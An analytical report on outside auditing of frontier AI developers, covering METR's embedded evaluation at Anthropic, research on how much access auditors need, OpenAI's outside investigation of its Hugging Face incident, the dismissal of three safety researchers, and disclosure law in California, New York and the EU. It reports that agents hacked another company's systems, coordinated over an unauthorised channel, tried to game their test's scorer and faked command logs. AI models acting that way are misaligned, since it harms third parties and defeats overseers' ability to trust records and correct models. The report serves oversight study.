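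The arrangement falls well short of AAL-3, which requires several accredited auditors, authority to examine anything, and an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports. METR may already come close to meeting AAL-3's funding requirement, which is that someone other than the audited company must pay. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to its *Updates* for August 2026, though AI companies supply it with model access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models.

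Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who have an obvious interest in more auditing, helped write the scale. They still acknowledge that an audit at the lowest level, AAL-1, can establish little, because auditors take the company's statements "largely at face value". They add that some other professions would not call the result an audit.

A compliance review has the narrower purpose of checking whether the company did what its framework says. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) divide its design into six choices: who conducts it, which sources they use, how they judge compliance, what they disclose, what the company does about the findings, and when the review happens. They offer minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options for each. Even a modest review would have caught the overdue round of tests in Anthropic's first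 year under its policy. It might well have missed that Anthropic left techniques out of some tests, because only a reviewer who understood the tests would notice.

### How much access an audit needs

Evaluators have long argued for deeper access to the models. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without such access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Companies resist because each further layer of access could expose trade secrets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what an auditor gains from each layer of access and whether more data or computing power can replace it.

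They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as simulated auditors. They varied how much of the audited model each probe had access to, how many of the model's answers it was trained on, and how large it was. Access ranged from the model's final answer, to the probabilities behind that answer, to the intermediate calculations in the model's hidden layers. The results depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect.

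In a test of fairness, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Access to the model's hidden layers reduced the probe's error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because an auditor can calculate the gap from the model's outputs, given enough of them, without inside access.

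In another test, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored how well probes detected this, with 0.5 meaning guessing and 1 meaning perfect detection. A probe that had only the final answer stayed at 0.5 however much data or computing power it had. Adding each further kind of access, except the middle hidden layer, clearly raised the score, which reached roughly 0.7 on average.

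Nearly all the benefit of access to hidden layers for detecting lies by four language models came from a single layer, the one closest to the output. A probe with that layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90. A probe with the layer and all 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98.

These figures leave companies and evaluators some room to bargain. A company that wants to keep its architecture secret might offer evaluators one layer's activity and many transcripts, which would let them detect lies almost as well. Goyal and colleagues suggest that rules should specify the combination of access, data and computing power for each kind of audit. But more data can't make up for missing access when an auditor suspects the company of faking the model's responses, which is also when the company has most reason to refuse access.

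The experiments were very different from an audit of Anthropic. Two of the three used very small models, and in the third the models lied because they were instructed to. The lie detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in the training data, and it was close to chance on one kind. The study also did not test the value of documents, logs or interviews, which an auditor needs to find out who approved a release.

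### Clean rooms and clean teams

Companies considering a merger face a similar conflict, because they need to examine each other's finances and customers but will still be competitors if the deal falls through. So they put the sensitive files in a "clean room", an isolated physical or digital space, and admit only a "clean team", whose members take no part in decisions that the information could bias. The team studies the files there and reports its conclusions without taking the files out.

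Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to work in clean rooms when the material is sensitive enough. In the 2025 pilot, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of effective compute. In a clean room, one METR employee could recalculate the figure from training records and report only whether the estimate is right to within a certain margin. METR's other staff, including those who work with OpenAI, would never see the records.

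METR already limits access to information by sorting it into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). The companies have also discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would apply the clean-team principle to individuals, but it would burden a small field, since METR alone has a team at Anthropic and two assessments planned at OpenAI.

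A good clean room also protects the auditor from the company. If Anthropic can watch the evaluators run their tests, it can learn the questions, and its next model may do well only because the company knew them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want environments in which the company can neither observe nor influence the tests. Current practice falls short of this. METR's staff use Anthropic's laptops, and one measure under discussion in October was to have company employees observe embedded teams as they worked. With observers present, other employees might be reluctant to tell the evaluators about problems.

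Software may eventually let outside evaluators test a company's model while keeping both the model and the test private. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute by running evaluations inside a sealed part of a chip. So far they have tried it only on small systems outside commercial use.

### Objections to embedded evaluation

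The most obvious complaint is that METR's team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell told Global Security Mag for its article *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Krell thinks the comparison hurts Anthropic's case, because bank supervision has whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the internal documents.

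Small teams can find faults. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Showing that no serious fault exists is much harder, though random sampling helps. If one record in 100 shows some failure, an evaluator who reads 300 records chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one example (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only one record in 10,000 shows it, the chance is about 3%. Six people could therefore give fair assurance that a failure is not widespread if they drew the sample themselves from a complete set of records, but they could easily miss a single bad decision.

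AI could do more of the reading, but the first attempts were discouraging. During the August investigation of OpenAI's agents, the evaluators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

Krell's objection would be weaker if Anthropic gave more people access. The company's control over who gets access is harder to remedy. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can decline to renew an arrangement they regret. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood stood by the findings of their August report on OpenAI, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement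 calls in drafting and redacting it.

Publicity gives METR some protection, because Anthropic has announced the arrangement and its terms. If Anthropic sent METR away after a harsh report, people would notice and draw their own conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors already do. But this rule can't help when a company never lets an auditor in. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter in which evaluators ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House accord on independent evaluation requires none of this and does not specify how companies should conduct the reviews.

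Personal and commercial ties raise other doubts. METR has disclosed its staff's friendships with employees of AI companies. Accenture has a closer financial connection. Its AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The evaluators' letter opposes embedding anyone who has other significant business with the company. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also awkward, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned the idea down.

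Accounting rules would catch some of these ties and miss others. One common test is whether a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A consultancy as large as Accenture would probably pass it easily, despite the joint business group. METR's problem is social, so a limit on fees would not address it. Brundage and colleagues also recommend waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, public registers of interests, and a ban on lead auditors holding shares in the company they audit. They admit that few people have the necessary expertise and that many of those hold such shares, so they would allow specialists who disclose their conflicts to contribute to part of an audit. That seems a reasonable compromise while the field is small, though readers will have to judge how much each disclosed tie matters.

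The companies also doubt whether evaluators can keep secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information. Embedding evaluators reduces this danger because the files can stay on the company's machines, but the evaluators still remember what they have read. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that some of it will end up with a rival. Rules that limit who sees what address this worry better than a veto over publication, which can't stop a private conversation.

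### Publishing evidence and certifying claims

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity, thinks the discussion of auditors is further along than the science. Cotra argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. No company has published a set of claims that covers all the important questions, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests, so an auditor could confirm every score and still not know whether the model was dangerous.

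Cotra thinks the field first needs far more evidence, much of which companies should produce and publish themselves. Outside evaluators should behave more like scientists than inspectors, by forming hypotheses about what could go wrong, testing them in many different ways, and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they could examine the evidence and disagree with the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions.

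Cotra expects three benefits from this evidence transparency. Companies would learn how their rivals handle practical problems such as monitoring, in enough detail to try the methods themselves. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company employees from moving fast, could help set safety standards. The public could also tell good evaluators from bad ones. This last benefit is the best available answer to the worry about friendly evaluators, because outsiders can challenge a lenient reading only if the evidence is published.

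Sharing evidence with competitors is also what Anthropic feared when it redacted METR's assessment of research speed. The two positions conflict less than they appear to. If Anthropic published a better way to catch a misbehaving agent and every rival copied it, the public would probably be safer, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to a training method that doubles the pace of research. The difficult cases are those in which one piece of evidence reveals both. A clean room may be the best option there, though the public would have to trust the people who went in.

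Cotra accepts that complete transparency is impossible. The August report on OpenAI explained its methods in an appendix but left out the investigators' code and the instructions they had given their AI tools. Cotra still thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. METR could not say the same of its November assessment at Anthropic, although it had seen much more there.

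The argument is strongest against certificates of safety. METR agreed with Anthropic's rating in the August risk report despite having doubts about the evidence, and a certificate would have recorded only the agreement. Auditors can still certify smaller claims if the company states them precisely. They can establish when a test took place, whether its results are reproducible, whether the deployed model is the one that staff tested, and who approved the release. They can also confirm that a redacted passage matches its label.

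These facts would settle many disputes about whether a company followed its framework, but few about whether the framework is good enough. An auditor with the logs could have certified how many training environments Anthropic's scan had missed. Outsiders would need to see much more of what the scan found to research whether the environments taught Claude to seek power.

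## OpenAI's outside investigation and the dismissal of three researchers

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spend six days working inside OpenAI to investigate how the models had behaved. In August they published their report, which Cotra thinks outsiders can judge for themselves. Five weeks after it was published, OpenAI fired three of its own safety researchers, one of whom had been the investigators' main technical contact.

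### Six days on site

The investigation was separate from the review of OpenAI's monitoring that METR and Redwood did the same summer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an agreement of 29 July that limited the investigators to seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had encouraged the misbehaviour. OpenAI added the last question, and the others resembled questions METR had already proposed for such incidents.

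The agreement let the investigators report on the models but not on OpenAI's handling of them, which left out most of what an auditor of the company's framework would want to know. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its own inquiry and planned repairs were good enough, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether it was part of a pattern. The last question became more pressing in November, when California sued OpenAI and the state's attorney general called the incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The August investigation provides no evidence for or against that claim.

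OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, partly to fix problems with the data. At first it gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. This search would tend to miss agents that had talked to the attackers without joining in. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from agents that had used an unauthorised message board to communicate. The investigators then tested whether the company's evidence was complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

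The investigators also had about 1.2 million entries from the board, the models' raw chains of thought, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

Time limited the investigation more than access did. Three people had at most 18 working days between them to review about 1,300 transcripts, or about 72 per person per day, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. AI agents did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, whereas another company's model would at least have had no part in it. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript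 it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### What the August report added

OpenAI had already disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August. It published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, the same day the investigators' 91-page report came out, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in a shorter statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that its models had communicated through unauthorised channels and entered other organisations' systems.

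Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, publicly reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and focused less on stealing the answers. This matters for assessing the risk because it suggests that the agents were attacking the means of checking their work.

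The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained faked records of the commands an agent had run. The investigators found only fakes that were small and obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The logs might therefore have been wrong even if the company had handed over everything and made none of the alterations that auditors usually worry about.

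The two reports do not fully confirm each other, because they may rely on the same work where they agree. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its own analysis. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

OpenAI allowed the investigators to describe the general scope and terms of their work, and could redact any other non-public information. Their redaction statement says that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. One noted redaction covers how OpenAI trained and used the internal research model, which the company withheld as intellectual property. The investigators also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI supplied roughly $400,000 in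 computing credits for the analysis. They were also wary of deterring other developers, so readers can probably rely on their figures more than on how alarming the report sounds.

### The dismissals

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October but did not name them at first. A spokesperson told The Wall Street Journal that three people had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The newspaper's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

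On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and let its safety researchers keep talking openly with outsiders. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also denied being the source of an article in The Information about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor. They said they had dealt with outside organisations "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite".

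All three researchers gave their own accounts of what happened, in the letter or in posts on X. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) report much of what follows.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
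|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation | How he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Helped investigate the incident and worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared intellectual property, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it |
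| Wang | Safety researcher who coined "pacing", a term for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up | She accessed an executive's email | She had needed the inbox for earlier work, could not get the access removed, and told an executive when she opened a sensitive message by accident |

Korbak believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. In a 9 October statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), OpenAI replied that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It also said it agreed with the letter on monitoring and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

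Neither side disputes that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week, that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, or that the company's stated reason was their handling of information. According to KJZZ, OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, so their contact with evaluators apparently played some part in the firings.

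The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke any rule and whether OpenAI used the rules as a pretext. Resolving the first question might not resolve the second, because an employer can find a real breach and still act on it only because the employee has become a nuisance. Outsiders would need to know what the policy said, what the three shared or opened, and whether OpenAI had let other employees do the same. They also don't know what the further breach of trust was. METR knows what Korbak told it but declined to comment.

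OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normally fair to the employees. That is a weaker reason to withhold the details from the people it fired, and Balesni has invited the company to send its specific concerns directly to the three researchers. Mowshowitz writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record, but he also accepts that "mishandling" could describe anything from a pretext to conduct that left the company little choice.

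### The contracts that followed

Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, since METR was one of the four assessors it engaged in November. But the new agreements limit talking to staff, which matters especially after the dismissals.

If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with that person, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no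 standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Korbak called Altman's September promise of employee-level access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, has published the terms of its contract. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce accepts no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

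Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but is not allowed to publish any results about such models. This restriction is serious because an internal research model accounted for nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face incident. If Transluce found the same behaviour in another internal model, the board committee would learn of it, but the public would not.

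OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. It included this in the principles for outside assessors that it issued in September, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), and the protocols in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provide for "responsible disclosure periods". A delay makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could use, but less so for a finding that the company skipped a test, because that gives an attacker nothing to exploit.

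### Why auditors depend on staff

Evaluators who cannot search a company's systems can request only data that they know or suspect exists. During the August investigation, an OpenAI researcher helped Wijk and colleagues check that 18.8 million files outside their main dataset did not contain intentional messages. Another researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took assignments from one another. The investigators had no mandate to pursue this, but they published the remark, so others now know to ask about it.

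An employee who worries about losing her job has little reason to volunteer such a remark. She may be fired for saying too much, and the evaluators will probably never notice if she says too little, so it is sensible for her to answer only what she is asked. The company could then give the evaluators every document they requested and still leave them with a poor understanding of its models.

OpenAI's safety researchers know about unreleased models, and somebody had recently told The Information about the company's new designs, so OpenAI can't reasonably let each employee decide alone what to share with outsiders. But staff need to know the limits to follow them, and the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules could list the subjects staff may discuss with evaluators and name someone who can quickly approve anything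 else. They would also make it easier to tell a leak from an authorised conversation, which would help OpenAI if its account of the dismissals is true.

### Exit agreements and whistleblower law

OpenAI has used contracts to silence critics before. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left the company in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of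 the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

OpenAI had also reportedly fired two researchers that spring, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, as Transformer noted in *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Aschenbrenner says the company used a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. Releasing people from exit agreements does not settle a dispute about why someone was fired.

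California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, gives some protection to AI employees. Developers may not retaliate against staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, or use contracts to stop them from reporting, when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

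Sayidali and colleagues think SB 53's test for danger is too strict, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also leaves outside evaluators off its list of recipients for protected reports. Korbak's internal warnings about monitoring might have qualified for protection if he reasonably believed they concerned a catastrophic risk. His conversations with METR probably would not have, even though OpenAI had brought METR in and made him METR's contact.

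The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. They would not have to show that the danger is catastrophic or that anyone has broken a law. Employees could report the danger to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who faced retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep such disputes out of court.

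Congress has not passed the act. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that contained nearly the same protections. Grassley tried to pass the act by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Democrats won control of both chambers that month. If the present Congress does not pass the protections before it ends in January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

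### An employee who thinks a threshold was crossed

Suppose a researcher at a large Californian developer tests whether the company's models can help with biological weapons. A new model scores above the pass mark, but the company's next public report puts it below the capability threshold. The researcher believes the company has hidden the result.

She may be wrong. Her managers may have concluded from other evidence that the test was too easy, and some frameworks allow a company to reset an early warning level for this reason. The company may also have told the state in private. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* explains that California receives confidential reports on the risks from models that companies use internally, though these need not mention her test. The law requires only that she have reasonable cause for her belief, so she doesn't have to rule out every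 innocent explanation.

Her safest first step is to report the discrepancy through the internal channel, which SB 53 protects and which may produce an explanation. If it doesn't, she can go to the attorney general. Her case is much stronger if she argues that the company broke the act by ignoring its own published framework or misleading the public about a catastrophic risk, because she then doesn't have to show that the model could kill more than 50 people.

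A vaguer threshold would weaken that case. If her company had promised to act when AI doubles the speed of its research, as Anthropic has, she might estimate the speed-up at 2.1 times while her managers estimate it at 1.97. With no agreed way to measure it, their dispute would look more like a scientific disagreement than a broken promise. She would have to rely on the danger itself, and a doubling of research speed does not injure anyone directly. The federal bill would set a lower bar for danger, but she would still have to explain what specific harm she feared.

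She might prefer to tell an embedded evaluator, who could understand the test results better than a government lawyer. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team. At OpenAI, unless she was on the approved list, Apollo would have to involve the company before discussing her concern in any depth, so she could not count on staying anonymous. SB 53 would not clearly protect her at either company, because a company's permission to speak is not a legal right, and going to a journalist would protect her even less. Legislators could close much of this gap by adding company-invited evaluators to the list of people an employee may tell.

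If a company fired an employee after she made a protected report, it might well cite a breach of its information policy, since she would probably have copied or forwarded test results to support her claim. A dated written report would at least show what she had disclosed, to whom, and how soon the dismissal followed. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, so he has little to check against the company's records.

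## Publication and redaction rules in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, which would protect that researcher's report to the attorney general, also governs what her company must publish about its threshold and what it may redact. New York has passed a close copy that takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, companies that have signed a code of practice must show their full frameworks to a public authority, but they may have to publish less than California requires.

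### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall on "large" developers, whose yearly revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Outsiders can't always tell who is covered, since companies often keep the scale of their training secret. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year and consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify who meets them.

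A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects. These include how it sets capability thresholds and tests models against them, which safeguards follow, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. But the framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" each subject, so a company with a weak threshold can comply by describing it accurately. A California State Assembly analysis concluded that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

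If the company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues had found no clear justification for the loosened wording at Google DeepMind and xAI. The act now requires one for any such change that is material, but it doesn't require the justification to be a good one. A company may also follow a new text for up to 30 days while outsiders still hold it to the old one.

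With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card before the act took effect in January 2026. Had it done so afterward, it could have violated the act as well as broken a promise. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or a company's compliance with its framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

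The act allows a company to redact these published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe the character of each redaction and justify it "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and must keep the removed information for five years.

This list is shorter than Anthropic's, which also protects "other confidential business information", and it doesn't allow redactions that only spare a company embarrassment. Trade secrecy could still cover a lot. SB 53 doesn't define trade secrets, but the original New York bill, as printed by the New York State Senate, used a common definition, under which information qualifies if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company might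 argue that a test's pass mark meets that definition.

A bigger gap in the redaction rule is that it applies only to text a company includes in a document and then removes. A company that describes its approach to thresholds in general terms and keeps the pass mark in an internal manual has no redactions to justify. METR ran into the same problem in its reviews of Anthropic.

### What California receives in confidence

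Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. These summaries could be important because most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an internal model. Only staff with a specific need to know may read them, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. The act lets officials forward incident reports and employees' warnings to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but this provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries.

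The summaries may also leave out faster research, the danger that worried METR most in November. Besides requiring more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the act counts a risk as catastrophic only if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evades control. Doubling research speed is none of these, though it may make them more likely. Anthropic may have told the state that its research speed had nearly doubled, or concluded that the act didn't require it to do so.

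Only the attorney general can sue to enforce these rules, and the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that the rules count as large, and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion. A company found to have broken its own safety framework would probably suffer more from the damage to its reputation than from the fine.

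### New York's amended RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the RAISE Act into line with California's act.

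When New York amended its bill, it gave up a right that would have helped an auditor. The original wording, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see a company's safety protocol on request, "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". It also required developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. Neither provision is in the amended bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026).

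The amended act uses California's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, but applies only to models developed, deployed or operating in New York. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the codified section on publication, sets out the same ten subjects for a framework, the same grounds for redaction, and the same duties to describe and justify redactions and to keep the removed information for five years. Its wording differs in requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. The attorney general could therefore argue that describing a threshold in one vague sentence is not enough, though no court can test that argument before 2027.

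New York's enforcement is somewhat stronger. Fines for a repeat violation can reach $3 million, and a company must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will administer the act. These developers must file a statement with the office before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The office will publish a list of those that have filed, so New Yorkers can see which companies have accepted that the act covers them.

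The office will also receive confidential summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models. Companies must send these quarterly unless the office agrees to another schedule, whereas in California a company only has to notify the state of the schedule it has picked. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sharing them with the attorney general.

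The office's power to write rules could matter more than any of this. Under the act, the office may consider further reporting requirements, including "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". If it required companies to send unredacted frameworks, New York would recover much of the access it gave up in March. But a company could challenge such a rule in court, and would no doubt point out that legislators had removed a similar right from the bill.

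### What the European Union's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk, and the European Commission can designate smaller models too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws and voluntary schemes by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the European rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law. They cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, for example.

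Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which has a chapter on safety and security. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

Signatories give two kinds of document to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must give it unredacted access to their framework within five business days after confirming the framework. They must also send a model report, which explains why the company thinks a particular model is safe enough to release, how it assessed the risks and which safeguards it applied. The AI Office must have this report by the time the model goes on the European market, with nothing removed except what national security law requires. A company acting in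 good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version at once. The AI Office doesn't approve models in advance, so people may already be using a model when the office reads the report.

The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. The company makes the initial judgement. Mistral signed the code, yet the Future of Life Institute found no public framework from it in June 2026. Mistral may have given the AI Office an unpublished framework, or it may think that none of its models poses a systemic risk, but outsiders can't tell which.

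Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, ask for access to the source code, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require safeguards or order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

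### One redacted threshold under three sets of rules

Suppose that, under a company's full framework, a model reaches Level 2 if at least 40% of novices who use it can correctly plan a certain laboratory task, compared with 10% of those who have only a search engine. In the public version, the company removes the task's name and both percentages, and adds a note that it has withheld test details for public safety.

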